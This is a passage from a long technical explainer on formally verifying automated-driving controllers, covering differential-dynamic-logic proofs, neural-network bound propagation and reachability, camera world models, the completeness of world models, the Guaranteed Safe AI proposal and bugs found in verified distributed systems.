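The first version is cautious because it assumes that the nominal controller may accelerate at the maximum rate *A*. In a more permissive version, Selvaraj and colleagues replaced *A* with the acceleration *a* that the nominal controller has requested. This change makes the formula wrong when the car stops before the cycle ends.

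Suppose the car is moving at 1.5 m/s, 30 centimetres from the line. The cycle lasts one second, the hardest braking is 5 m/s², and the nominal controller requests braking at 3 m/s². The car would stop after 37.5 centimetres, past the line. But the formula applies the equations of motion for the full second, as if the car reversed after stopping. By the end of the second, this puts the car back where it started, moving backwards at 1.5 m/s, and the formula gives a required distance of 22.5 centimetres. Because that is less than 30 centimetres, the safety controller would pass the request on. Selvaraj and colleagues fixed the error by using the ordinary stopping distance, *v*²/(2|*a*|), whenever the car stops within the cycle.

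They noticed that a small change to the model would have hidden the error. If *plant* always ran for exactly *T* seconds, the guarantee would have had to hold only at the end of each full cycle, and KeYmaera X would have accepted a proof with the wrong formula. A companion paper, *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022), gives conditions on the assumptions and the loop invariant that rule out some modelling errors of this kind. The model may also differ from the software in the car. Selvaraj's doctoral thesis, *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods* (2022), presents a proof-of-concept method for deriving models from driving software automatically.

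### The assumptions behind the lane-keeping proof

To complete the proof, Selvaraj and colleagues had to write down what the safety controller needs from everything around it:

- The critical position is never closer than *v*²/(2*b*).
- The nominal controller's requests stay within their limits.
- The car carries out the chosen acceleration exactly.
- The next decision comes within *T* seconds.
- The car never rolls backwards.

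They turn several of these assumptions into requirements for the engineers who build the other components. The last one restricts the operating domain, because a car might slide backwards on a steep, slippery road. They also acknowledge that real cars have delays and disturbances, so the third assumption is often false as stated.

The first assumption excludes the most dangerous cases. As with RSS, the guarantee doesn't cover a child who steps out too close for the car to stop. The assumption is reasonable for judging the controller, because no controller could stop the car in time. For judging the whole car, how often people step out that close matters more.

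### Bounding a network's output

The nominal controller in this design could be a neural network, since the safety controller can overrule it. Proving something about the network's own decisions requires a different tool, called a verifier. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) defines the problem as deciding whether *ψ*(*f*(*x*)) is true for every input *x* in a set *X*, where *f* is the network and *ψ* is the property to be proved. Verifiers usually search for a counterexample, and they prove the property by showing that none exists.

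The main method is *bound propagation*. The verifier starts with the range of each input and works through the network layer by layer, calculating a range that must contain each neuron's value. This range is an over-approximation, meaning that it includes every value the neuron can take and possibly others. If every value in the output range is acceptable, so is every output the network can give for those inputs.

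A network with two neurons shows why the ranges become too wide. Most of these networks use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Let the input *x* lie between −1 and 1, let neuron *p* compute ReLU(*x* + 1) and neuron *q* compute ReLU(*x*), and let the output be *p* − 2*q*. The true output rises from 0 at *x* = −1 to 1 at *x* = 0, then falls back to 0 at *x* = 1.

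| Method | Calculated output range |
|---|---|
| Separate range for each neuron | −2 to 2 |
| Straight-line limits | 0 to 2 |
| Straight-line limits, with the input split at 0 | 0 to 1 (exact) |

Taken separately, *p* lies between 0 and 2 and *q* between 0 and 1, so *p* − 2*q* could range from −2 to 2. This allows *p* to be 0 while *q* is 1, which can't happen because both depend on the same *x*. Limits that are straight-line functions of *x* keep part of that connection. Neuron *p* is exactly *x* + 1, and *q* lies between 0 and (*x* + 1)/2, so the output lies between 0 and *x* + 1, which is at most 2. The remaining error comes from the bend in *q* at *x* = 0. Splitting the input there makes the range exact, because neither half contains the bend.

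A better choice of line would also solve this tiny case. In a large network, however, thousands of neurons may switch between on and off within the input set, and *n* such neurons have up to 2ⁿ on/off combinations. Verifiers therefore split the problem into cases only where they need to, a strategy called branch and bound. α,β-CROWN, which won this year's international competition for these tools, combines this strategy with straight-line limits calculated on graphics chips. The competition report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), still describes neural-network verification as an open problem.

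Ladner and colleagues also describe a gap between the proof and the running network. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. When an output is close to the limit set by a property, two programs running the same network on the same input can therefore produce results on opposite sides of that limit. The organisers chose one reference program and gave full points for counterexamples that missed violating the property by no more than 0.0001. These rules don't apply to a car, so a developer would need to leave a margin larger than the rounding error.

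### From one decision to a whole drive

Each steering command changes what the controller sees next, so bounding a single command isn't enough to prove that a car stays in its lane. *Reachability analysis* accounts for this feedback. It starts with a set of possible states, such as positions and speeds, and bounds the commands the controller could give in them. From these it calculates a set that contains every state the car could be in one step later, then repeats the process from that set.

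Errors can grow quickly in such a loop. Suppose a car is within 1 metre of the lane centre, and its controller removes half of the remaining offset every second. After ten seconds, the car is within a millimetre of the centre. A verifier that tracks the offset and the correction as separate ranges starts with an offset between −1 and 1 metre and a correction between −0.5 and 0.5 metres. Subtracting the correction from the offset gives a range of −1.5 to 1.5 metres, because the calculation ignores that the correction always points towards the centre. After ten steps, the calculated range extends about 58 metres either side of the centre.

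Better methods describe the state and the command with the same underlying variables, which preserves the relationship between them. *Star sets*, one such description, pass through the linear parts of a network exactly, so only the nonlinear parts need approximation. The sets still widen over time, and a conventional analysis covers only a fixed number of steps.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, argue that a guarantee lasting seconds isn't enough for cruise control, which should be safe however long the trip is. They combine the two kinds of proof. The first, in differential dynamic logic, shows that a car stays safe forever if its controller always picks an acceleration from an allowed set, which depends on the current state. A verifier then checks that the network's choice lies in that set for every state that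 satisfies the proof's invariant. If it does, the guarantee covers the network for drives of any length, without a step-by-step analysis of the loop.

The method has been applied to cruise control, steering and aircraft collision avoidance. For the aircraft networks, it proved some scenarios safe and found every region containing counterexamples in the unsafe ones. This is the strongest kind of result available for a learned controller because it covers the network's actual parameters and has no time limit. But the cruise-control network receives only the gap to the car ahead and the relative speed, and the car ahead never changes speed.

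### No equation for the camera

An end-to-end controller receives a camera image rather than the gap as a number. Let *s* be the state of the road and the car, *P*(*s*) the image the camera takes in that state, *C* the controller and *f* the motion of the car. The next state is then *f*(*s*, *C*(*P*(*s*))). Engineers have equations for *f*, and the trained network is a very long formula for *C*. But nobody has an equation for *P*, which would have to describe every road surface, shadow and pedestrian's coat.

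Reachability analysis can't complete its first step without *P*, because there is no way to determine which images correspond to a given set of states. Researchers often instead verify a network on all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel. This avoids the problem without solving it, because a small limit excludes the same road at night, and a limit large enough to include it also includes images that no camera could take.

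Another approach replaces *P* with something a verifier can handle. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) does this for scenes made of Gaussian splats, which are blurred, coloured blobs that a computer fits to photographs of a real place. It bounds every image the scene could produce as the camera moves through a range of positions. The bounds are mathematically sound for the reconstructed scene, which may differ from the place itself.

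### A learned image model in place of the camera

*Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou et al., December 2025) replaces the camera with a learned world model that turns a state into an image. Earlier researchers had used image generators with extra random inputs, which add variety to the images. A verifier has to allow for every value of those inputs, which makes the set of possible images much larger. Geng and colleagues' model has no random inputs, so each state gives exactly one image.

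They trained the image model on 10,000 pairs of states and images. The training penalised differences between the generated and true images, and between the controller's actions in response to them. With the model in place of the camera, every part of the loop had a formula, so they could propagate Star sets through the image model, the controller and the equations of motion for 20 steps.

Their three tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, getting a car up a hill, and swinging a pendulum upright. All are standard exercises from a software collection called Gym, and none is road driving. The images were greyscale, 96 by 96 pixels. For each task, the group divided the starting states into 3,600 to 6,400 small cells and tried to prove that every start in a cell leads to the goal. To check the results, they ran 100 starts from each cell with the true images.

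These proofs apply to a system in which a learned model replaces the camera. To extend them to the system with true images, Geng and colleagues used *conformal prediction*, a statistical method. For each of a set of random starts, they ran the system once with true images and once with generated ones, and recorded the largest difference between the two runs. They then chose a limit high enough that the difference for a new start from the same distribution would stay within it with a probability of at least 95%, and widened the final set of states by that limit.

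| Task | Successful cells confirmed with the image model alone | Confirmed after widening |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 85% | 13% |
| Car on a hill | 96% | 94% |
| Pendulum | 93% | 65% |

The verifier never confirmed a cell in which a test run failed. The drop is large for the cart because a small error there grows quickly, and the same may be true of a car at speed.

The final theorem is therefore partly inductive. If new starts come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, a randomly chosen start leads to the goal with a probability of at least 95%. The failures could all come from one region of starting states. A stronger claim needs more data, because a limit that holds with probability 1 − *α* requires at least (1 − *α*)/*α* recorded runs. That is 19 runs for 95%, but about 100 million for a failure chance of one in 100 million. Test driving has the same difficulty, as the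 zero-failure bound showed. The "true" images in these experiments also came from simulation software, not a physical camera.

In a later version of the study, Geng and colleagues dropped the statistical step and said that their proofs hold only for the system that includes the image model. They added a braking task with four state variables, two of which, the strength of the brakes and the basic rate of slowing, don't show in the image. After 800 seconds of computing, their best method left 56% of the starting states undecided. Across the four tasks, the image model and controller together caused an average of 67% to 78% of the excess width in the calculated sets, and the equations of motion caused the rest.

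### A straight line between two pictures

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, a September study from Western Michigan University, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) asked a narrower question about driving: how far can fog, darkness or a low sun push a network's steering away from what it would be in clear weather? Their networks controlled only the steering of a car moving at a constant 20 mph in the CARLA simulator, on a highway and an urban main road. For each road, they trained two networks, one on clear images alone and one on all four conditions.

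At each of many points along a road, they rendered the same view in clear weather and in, say, fog. They then defined a set of images by blending the two:

*image*(*s*) = *clear* + *s* × (*fog* − *clear*), for *s* from 0 to 1

This reduces thousands of pixels to one unknown number, which suits a verifier well. The group cut the range of *s* into 16 pieces and bounded the steering on each. With only four pieces, one bound was 7% above the limit.

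They derived the limit from the width of the lane. The simulated car had 67 centimetres to spare on each side, and at 20 mph a constant steering error of about 0.84 degrees would take it to the edge of the lane in 1.85 seconds. They chose 1.85 seconds based on when cars began to leave the lane on the highway, and used the same value on the main road. A network passed if its steering error, averaged over all points on the road, stayed within 0.84 degrees for every combination of strengths. On the main road, which had 133 points, testing ten strengths at each point by driving would take 10¹³³ runs. The verifier covered all of these combinations, and all the strengths in between, in a few minutes.

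Ghalan and colleagues compared the verification results with simulated laps in 12 cases, leaving out clear weather, where the error is zero by definition. Verification and driving agreed in ten. In the other two, the main-road network trained on all conditions drove safely in fog and at night but failed verification. The verifier had found that if the strength of the condition varied from point to point, it could push the average error about 20% over the limit. Fog in CARLA is uniform along the road, so no lap could have tested fog that varies this way.

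Two of the ten agreements are less convincing. On the main road, the network trained only on clear images left its lane on every lap in full-strength fog and in full-strength low sun. It also failed verification in both conditions, because its average error exceeded the limit at intermediate strengths, reaching 101% of the limit in fog and 187% in low sun. At full strength, however, the error was only 69% of the limit in fog and 37% in low sun, so the network met the criterion at the strength where it left its lane. Ghalan and colleagues say that the larger errors at intermediate strengths explain the failed laps, but the car never met those strengths on those laps.

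The averaging is a likely reason. Neighbouring points are 1.6 seconds apart, so a car can leave its lane between two of them. Errors of ten times the limit at two neighbouring points would use up the car's margin in about 0.6 seconds, but would raise the average over 133 points by only 0.15 of the limit. The group had first tried testing the worst single image, but this rejected networks that drove well. Their theorem therefore bounds an average steering error at recorded camera positions, but doesn't guarantee that the car stays in its lane.

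The blended images approximate the simulator's renderings, which themselves approximate real camera images. A network may not respond to a half-and-half blend of clear and foggy images as it would to thin fog. The group saw a similar mismatch when they first tried a standard fog formula. Its images matched CARLA's fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to them than to the rendered fog. The group also considered real photographs, but found that pairs taken on separate drives differ in viewpoint and traffic as well as weather. They left test drives at intermediate fog strengths for later work.

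### How large the verified networks are

The networks that Ghalan and colleagues verified have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons. They kept the networks small because larger ones take more computation to verify. They trained these networks to drive using a larger network of about 107,000 neurons, which they never verified. Depth was a particular problem, since deeper networks had bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide as shallower ones with the same number of neurons.

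The layers that Geng and colleagues list add up to about 37,000 parameters for the controller and 31,000 for the image model. KE:SAI's small driving network has 68 million parameters, about 1,800 times as many as that controller. The ratio for commercial cars is unknown. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, the survey from August 2026, notes that companies may use learned components without publishing comparable details of their design.

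According to the survey, most public papers on end-to-end driving report better test scores instead of formal guarantees, and formal verification of such controllers "remains much less developed than empirical benchmarking". The survey describes reachability analysis as difficult to scale to controllers that work from sensor data among many other road users.

Faster computers and better algorithms will probably let verifiers handle larger networks. Ghalan and colleagues argue that the limiting factor is how to describe the disturbances, not whether the mathematics is solvable, and this seems right for cameras. Even if a verifier could handle a network of any size, someone would still have to specify which images a real road can produce.

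## What a proof presupposes about the world

A proof needs a description of the possible roads, what vehicles and people can do on them, and the images a camera can take. Someone has to write this description before a computer can check that nothing in it leads to a crash. How well the proof applies to a real road depends on what the description leaves out.

### Missing variables, missing behaviours and wrong numbers

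A world model is complete for a given specification if it allows everything that can happen on the road and affect whether the specification is met. A model can be incomplete in three ways.

The model of the world that a proof assumes may lack a relevant variable. The distance formula in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) includes speeds, braking rates and a response time, but not water depth. A car that obeys the formula can still drive into floodwater, as some robotaxis have, and no choice of parameter values would prevent this.

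A proof's model of the world may include an object but omit one of its behaviours. The RSS rule for following covers the car ahead and its speed, but assumes that the car never drives backwards. A driver who overshoots a parking space and reverses violates that assumption.

Or it may contain a wrong number, such as a limit of 8 m/s² for a car that can brake at 10.

A wrong parameter value is the easiest error to fix. The RSS theorem holds for a range of values, so a new limit changes the safe distance but not the proof. Adding a behaviour to the model usually means proving the theorem again. Adding a variable, such as water depth, also requires new equations and often a new sensor, because the controller has to measure the variable to respond to it.

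A missing variable does no harm if the model already allows its effects. Suppose a model has no variable for rain, oil or tyre wear, but lets the car's maximum braking take any value from 2 to 8 m/s² at any moment. It covers most wet roads and worn tyres, but not a car floating on water, which can't brake at even 2 m/s². Computer scientists call this kind of freedom *nondeterminism*, meaning that the model allows several possible next events and contains no information about which will occur.

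### What carries over to the road

Let *R* be the set of all drives that can occur in reality with a given controller, and *M* the set of drives that the world model allows with it. The model is an over-approximation if *R* is contained in *M*. In that case, a proof that no drive in *M* contains a crash also shows that no drive in *R* does. Extra drives in *M* don't weaken this argument, and it doesn't require knowing how probable any drive is. But if *M* lacks even one real drive, the proof doesn't cover that drive, which could contain a crash.

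A proof that the car eventually arrives is harder to carry over to the road than a proof that it never crashes. A crash happens at a definite moment, so it's enough for *M* to contain every real drive up to each moment. A failure to arrive has no such moment, since a car that has waited ten minutes at a junction may still get across. A proof of arrival applies to the road if *M* contains every real drive in full, including any that go on forever. But a model broad enough for a safety proof to apply to the road will rarely allow a proof of arrival. If other drivers may do anything within their limits of speed and braking, they may block the junction forever. To prove arrival, an engineer has to assume that a gap eventually appears, which removes drives from *M*, possibly including real ones.

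The weaker claim that the car *can* arrive doesn't carry over from the model *M* to real roads either. The verifier can prove it by finding a single drive in *M* that ends at the destination, but that drive may be one that wouldn't happen on a real road. For example, it may depend on a lorry driver braking to let the car in where no real lorry driver would.

### The price of allowing more

When an engineer adds a drive to a world model, the controller must be safe on that drive too. Adding drives therefore can never increase the number of provably safe controllers, and usually reduces that number.

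In the earlier example, with both cars travelling at 20 m/s, the rear car needs a gap of 43.2 metres. If the front car may also reverse after it stops, at up to 2 m/s for up to five seconds, it can come back 10 metres, so the rear car needs 53.2 metres. If there is no limit on how long the front car may reverse, no gap is enough, and nobody can prove that the rear car will avoid a collision, even if it is parked.

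At that point, a developer can exclude the behaviour from the model, which makes the model less complete, or change the specification. RSS does some of both. Its broader claim is that a compliant car doesn't *cause* crashes, so a collision with a reversing car need not count against it.

### Proofs that hold because no road fits

Adding assumptions has the opposite effect, and it can go too far. The statement "if A then S" is false only if A is true and S is false. If no road could satisfy A, the statement is true whatever S is, and logicians call it *vacuously* true.

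Suppose one engineer adds to a model the assumption that the road always lets a car brake at 6 m/s² or more. Another, preparing the same model for winter, adds that the road is icy and that no car on ice can brake harder than 1 m/s². Each assumption is reasonable for some road, but no road satisfies both. A proof tool can correctly derive from the two that a car accelerating towards a stationary lorry will never hit it. The same problem arises in differential dynamic logic if a model includes a test that is always false. The logic discards every run that fails a test, so no runs remain, and any guarantee about all runs is trivially true.

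One real drive that satisfies every assumption shows that the assumptions don't contradict each other, but they can still make a particular theorem true regardless of how the controller behaves. For example, a model may include a pedestrian while its assumptions together keep her on the pavement. Many real drives fit that model, and the theorem that the car never hits her is true however the car brakes.

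### A strategy the car would not regret

If a model can't include everything, its designers need a way to decide when it has enough detail. In *Does It Pay to Extend the Perimeter of a World Model?*, Damm and Finkbeiner (2011) call the set of phenomena that a model includes its perimeter. They regard a model that includes everything as "of philosophical interest only" and propose asking whether adding a phenomenon would help the designer choose a better strategy.

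One way to compare strategies is by whether a designer would regret choosing them. The designer first ranks the goals, for example putting safety above avoiding unnecessary braking. A *disturbance* is something the car can't control, such as an obstacle or a damaged tyre. Strategy *t* dominates strategy *s* if, for every sequence of disturbances, each outcome that *t* can lead to is at least as good as some outcome that *s* could have led to. A dominant strategy, meaning one that dominates every other, may still fail, but if a tyre bursts and the car would have crashed under any strategy, the designer has no reason to regret the choice.

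Their example is a driver-assistance system that receives a warning when an obstacle is ahead. In the simple model, the road has no lanes, so the obstacle may or may not be in the car's way. The refined model has two lanes, and the warning appears only if the obstacle is in the car's lane. The table gives the outcomes after a warning, provided the tyres hold.

| Strategy | Model without lanes | Model with lanes |
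|---|---|---|
| Never brake | Either a crash, or safe with no braking | A crash |
| Brake only at a warning | Safe, after braking | Safe, after braking |
| Always brake | Safe, but also brakes when there is no danger | Safe, but also brakes when there is no danger |

If the model leaves out lanes, braking may turn out to be a mistake, because the obstacle could have been in the other lane, but not braking may turn out to be a much worse one. Once the model includes lanes, braking only at a warning is never the worse choice, so the lane variable is worth adding. Adding another variable for the obstacle's colour would make no difference.

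Damm and Finkbeiner call a model *optimal* if one strategy dominates all others that use the same observations, and would still do so under any refinement of the model. The model without lanes fails the second condition. Their formal definition favours braking in that model, because it compares braking with the worst that could follow from not braking. But not braking does better in a refinement that puts the obstacle in the other lane.

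If a model allows a wet stretch of road to be either a puddle or a flood, either stopping or driving on could prove to be the wrong choice. Adding the water's depth to the model resolves this, provided the car can observe the depth. Damm and Finkbeiner treat these as separate conditions, because a model can include a phenomenon that the car has no sensor for. They give the example of an aircraft landing in wind shear, a sudden change in the wind. Whether it lands or crashes depends on chance if it has no wind shear sensor, but an autopilot with one can abort the approach.

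They also proved that a computer can check whether a model is optimal and, if it is, construct the dominant strategy. But the computation may take far too long to be practical for a city street. According to *Reactive Synthesis of Dominant Strategies* (2023), even deciding whether a dominant strategy exists can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the problem's size, though this is no worse than for strategies that guarantee their goals.

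A more basic limitation is that a refinement, as the paper defines it, can only remove possibilities that the simpler model allows. If the simple model has no way for water to stop a car, then a model with floods isn't a refinement of it, and the check doesn't cover floods. The criterion can therefore detect missing detail in a model that is already an over-approximation, but not behaviour that the model leaves out.

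### Whether anyone can prove completeness

One world model is easy to prove complete, namely the one that allows everything. No controller is provably safe in it.

A proof that a more useful model is complete needs premises about what can happen on real roads, and those premises are themselves a world model. A computer can check that a simple model covers a detailed one by matching every step of the detailed model to a step of the simple one, but this doesn't show that the detailed model covers everything that can happen on real roads.

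Physics can justify only some of the assumptions that a proof makes about other road users. A braking limit derived from tyre grip is more trustworthy than the hardest braking on record, but physical limits are wide. A lorry can hit a bridge and stop almost dead, and a person can step out from behind any parked van. Traffic moves at a useful speed because people mostly don't do the worst that is physically possible, and no physical law implies that they won't.

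A developer can prove that a list of cases is exhaustive as long as the last case is "anything else". For example, the car ahead either brakes at 8 m/s² or less, or it brakes harder. A proof can then cover the named cases, but someone has to estimate from observation how often "anything else" occurs and how often it ends badly. Observation can also refute a model. One car braking at 10 m/s² shows that a limit of 8 m/s² is wrong, though no number of gentler stops can show that the limit is right.

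So nobody can prove that a useful world model is complete. People disagree about how much that matters.

### "Modulo assumptions"

In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* (2024), the risk researcher David Manheim tried to answer critics who thought proof was useless in the physical world. He proposed building a safe car in layers, with a formally verified operating-system kernel, sensors with known failure rates, and RSS as the definition of safe driving. A neural network could drive while simpler, proved code restricted its outputs. Manheim originally wrote that if everyone on the road follows the rules, cars "will only have accidents if their sensors are incorrect".

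A commenter named Oliver called this a straightforward falsehood. Even if the sensors work, the road may be more slippery than the system estimates, or the software may misread the road layout. He wrote that RSS proves only that no accidents occur in "an extremely simplified toy world", and that the step from there to real roads is the central issue. He also wrote, wrongly, that RSS doesn't mention pedestrians. He later accepted that the paper covers them, though in his view very briefly.

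Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out, meteors and lightning. He argued that safety among many people can only mean that each party behaves responsibly, because preventing all harm would take a system powerful enough to control everyone. He replied that slippery roads are a matter for ordinary engineering analysis. Oliver answered that neither of them really cared about responsibility, and that a car could follow RSS and still drive recklessly among pedestrians if its assumptions about them were wrong.

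Another commenter doubted that so much could depend on the word "cause". A saboteur who pours oil on the road is to blame for the crash. It is less clear who is to blame if the oil came from an overturned lorry, or if the road is icy because the city was slow to salt it.

Oliver was right about the original sentence, as Manheim conceded in the correction. But a model can be simple without being a toy. Whether an omission matters depends on whether the model still covers its effects. RSS has no variable for the mood of the driver ahead, but it doesn't need one, because its rule for following allows for any braking up to the limit. Leaving out ice does matter, because ice can make the rear car brake more gently than the model allows.

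The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich made a broader objection in the same discussion. To act cautiously, a controller has to know how uncertain it is. He considers this problem solved for ordinary noise in familiar situations. For things unlike anything in its training, the controller needs an internal representation that distinguishes new things from familiar ones, and he believes nobody can guarantee that. The behaviour of toddlers, kangaroos and people on newly invented scooters is also hard to predict. He concluded that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". He suggested the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions" and proposed measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce the assumptions.

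Manheim agreed with the general claim and added the phrase to his title, but he denied that the claim undermined the narrower goal of a car that doesn't cause accidents. He argued that proving software has no technical vulnerabilities is worth doing even though a criminal can still trick an employee into revealing a password.

Dietterich's conclusion holds for proofs without assumptions about the world, but a proof doesn't always require the car to recognise what is new. If the model allows every unidentified object to move in any direction at up to 15 m/s, it covers both kangaroos and scooters up to that speed. The car still has to detect the object, which no theorem about braking guarantees. It would also have to drive very slowly near anything it couldn't identify. Assuming less about the world means the model must cover more possibilities, which has the drawback described above.

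Another commenter objected that Manheim's proved gate around the network would either restrict the car so much that it couldn't drive well, or allow actions that nobody could prove safe. Manheim acknowledged that this was the hardest part, but replied that following the RSS rules mostly means restricting speed, which simple code can check. The proved safety controller for lane-keeping supports his reply, but only for one narrow task. Nobody in the exchange described a gate that would work for a whole drive across a city.

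### Guaranteed Safe AI

Manheim was defending a small part of a much larger programme. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed that powerful AI systems of all kinds should come with a quantitative safety guarantee. This requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification in that model. The world model need only describe the future effects of the system and its environment that bear on the specification, but it must include all such potential effects and over-approximate them where feasible.

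They grade world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | Machine-learned models of cause and effect, tested against models that people have made |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited |
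| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of physical laws |
| 5 | None, because the guarantee holds in every possible world |

A video generator like those researchers use to predict traffic would be at level 1. Dalrymple and colleagues put hand-written models at level 4 or 5, which seems too generous for RSS. Nobody derived its braking limit from physical laws, and the limit doesn't hold in every possible world. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect physics wouldn't be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic, for example, also depends on facts about human cells that have to be observed. They suggest modelling human behaviour as nondeterministic, so that the verifier has to prove safety for a whole set of things a person might do.

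Self-driving cars are one of their examples. The specification would be a ranked set of rules. The world model, partly learned from data, would describe the car's other components, road users, weather and people's preferences. If monitoring software detected that the main assumptions no longer held, a backup system with a shorter specification and weaker assumptions would take over.

They anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model, and give three replies. The first is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a controller proved safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If *ε* is one in a million, the probability of a safe hour is at least 96.4%. A guarantee of no more than one failure per million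 hours needs an *ε* below about three in 100 billion. These figures are pessimistic, since many errors in a model don't lead to a crash. But the proof can't supply *ε*, so the guarantee is no stronger than the evidence for *ε*.

Their second reply is that an AI system can seriously threaten humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would show that accurate world models are possible. That argument doesn't apply to cars, because a two-tonne vehicle is dangerous even without a plan.

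The best reply is the third, that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Judging safety from a driving record relies on such beliefs too. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people may start to drive more aggressively around automated cars as they get used to them, so that the cars' past record no longer predicts how safe they will be. The same change could make a proof's assumptions about other drivers false. The record still has the advantage that nobody has to list in advance what can happen.

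Critics have concentrated on the world model. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected that the proposal doesn't solve the problem and has "just moved it around a bit", since someone still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argued that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, software would struggle to obtain sufficiently accurate models and data. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young criticised the attempt to specify correct behaviour at all, partly because even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, which means that no fast general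 method for solving them is known. The NP-completeness argument is weak against verifiers, which often solve particular cases of such problems.

Hatfield-Dodds is right that a proof shifts the problem to checking assumptions about the world, but for driving that can be easier than checking the network. Engineers can measure how hard cars brake, but they can't tell whether a network is safe by inspecting its millions of parameters. This helps only with the assumptions that someone wrote down. If those leave out a variable such as water depth, it won't be on the engineers' list of things to measure.

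The proposal's main test so far has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research. Dalrymple designed it to show that AI could work in safety-critical physical systems under mathematical guarantees. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that the agency had dropped the part that would have trained specialised AI to use the programme's tools, because general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the skills anyway. The agency widened the tools' purpose from controlling physical systems to checking software, hardware and other things.

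In 2026, ARIA announced on its *Safeguarded AI* page that it would not go ahead with a planned second round of funding for physical applications, and that applications would focus on cybersecurity. Projects from the first round continue. Nora Ammann, another of the 17 authors, has taken over as director. In her programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that international agreement to put powerful AI behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. She also expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

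The best-funded attempt at such guarantees has therefore moved towards software, where the surroundings are easier to describe. The move isn't evidence that the physical approach failed. ARIA's stated reasons are the pace of AI and the urgency of cyberattacks, and it cancelled the second round while the first-round projects were still under way.

### Where verified software broke

Even in formally verified software, the assumptions are the weak point. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with computer-checked proofs that let several servers keep consistent copies of the same data. The group spent more than eight months looking for errors and found 16.

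None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols, the intricate rules by which the servers coordinate. Eleven came from false assumptions about the unverified code, network, disk or memory that the verified code relied on, and nine of those made servers crash or hang. Two were in specifications and three in the verification tools. Fonseca and colleagues attribute all 16 to mistaken assumptions, but they include assumptions about the tools and about what the specification covers.

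The 11 include all three kinds of incompleteness. Verdi's proof had no variable for stack memory, and a server ran out of it while helping another server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network. When the network delivered a message twice, a server applied the old update again and overwrote a newer one. Verdi also had a wrong number for the size of a buffer, which was too small to hold the message that a server received after missing about 200 requests.

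Some of the tools and specifications let a program pass without showing that it was correct. One of Chapar's checks repeated the condition that the program had just tested, so it could never fail. If the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that any program was correct, even one that asserted a falsehood. The prover did crash, because the package included the wrong libraries. Fonseca and colleagues also changed seven lines of IronFleet to switch off its protection against carrying out a request twice, and the program still passed. IronFleet's developers didn't accept that as a bug, because they had never meant the specification to require the protection.

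The group found no protocol errors in the verified systems, but found 12 in one year of bug reports for four unverified systems of the same general kind. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. Even so, finding none after a long search is good evidence that proof removes errors from the part it covers.

Most of the bugs were in a few hundred lines of code that connected the proved program to everything else. Fonseca and colleagues could therefore concentrate their testing there, and their tools automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs. In a car, this boundary is much larger because it includes the perception software and everyone else on the road. Chapar's developers could also have learned from their network's published standard that it doesn't protect against delivering a message twice. No such document describes how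 other drivers behave, so engineers have to learn that from recorded traffic.

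## Testing the assumptions against recorded driving

Recordings of traffic can show where a world model is wrong, but they can't prove that it is complete. Before releasing a car, a developer can count how often real road users break each assumption, check whether the model allows every recorded movement, and estimate how much is missing from the recordings. The developer can also remove an assumption from the proof to see which crashes become possible, which helps the developer decide what to measure first.

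### IEEE 2846

A developer can test only the assumptions that someone has written down. IEEE 2846, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in April 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model has to consider in common situations. When the car follows another vehicle, the model must include a limit on how hard the vehicle ahead can brake. For a vehicle behind the car, it must include limits on acceleration and response time, and a minimum for braking.

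IEEE (2022) restricts the assumptions to "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, meaning behaviour that is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The limits are still open to dispute because the standard gives symbols for them instead of numbers. A companion review of 30 technical documents found very different values for how fast a pedestrian moves. The average was 1.5 m/s at one type of crosswalk, and one study had a jaywalker at 4.6 m/s. The highest running speed was 12.4 m/s, roughly the top speed of the fastest sprinter ever timed, and a car that assumed pedestrians at every kerb could run that fast would hardly move.

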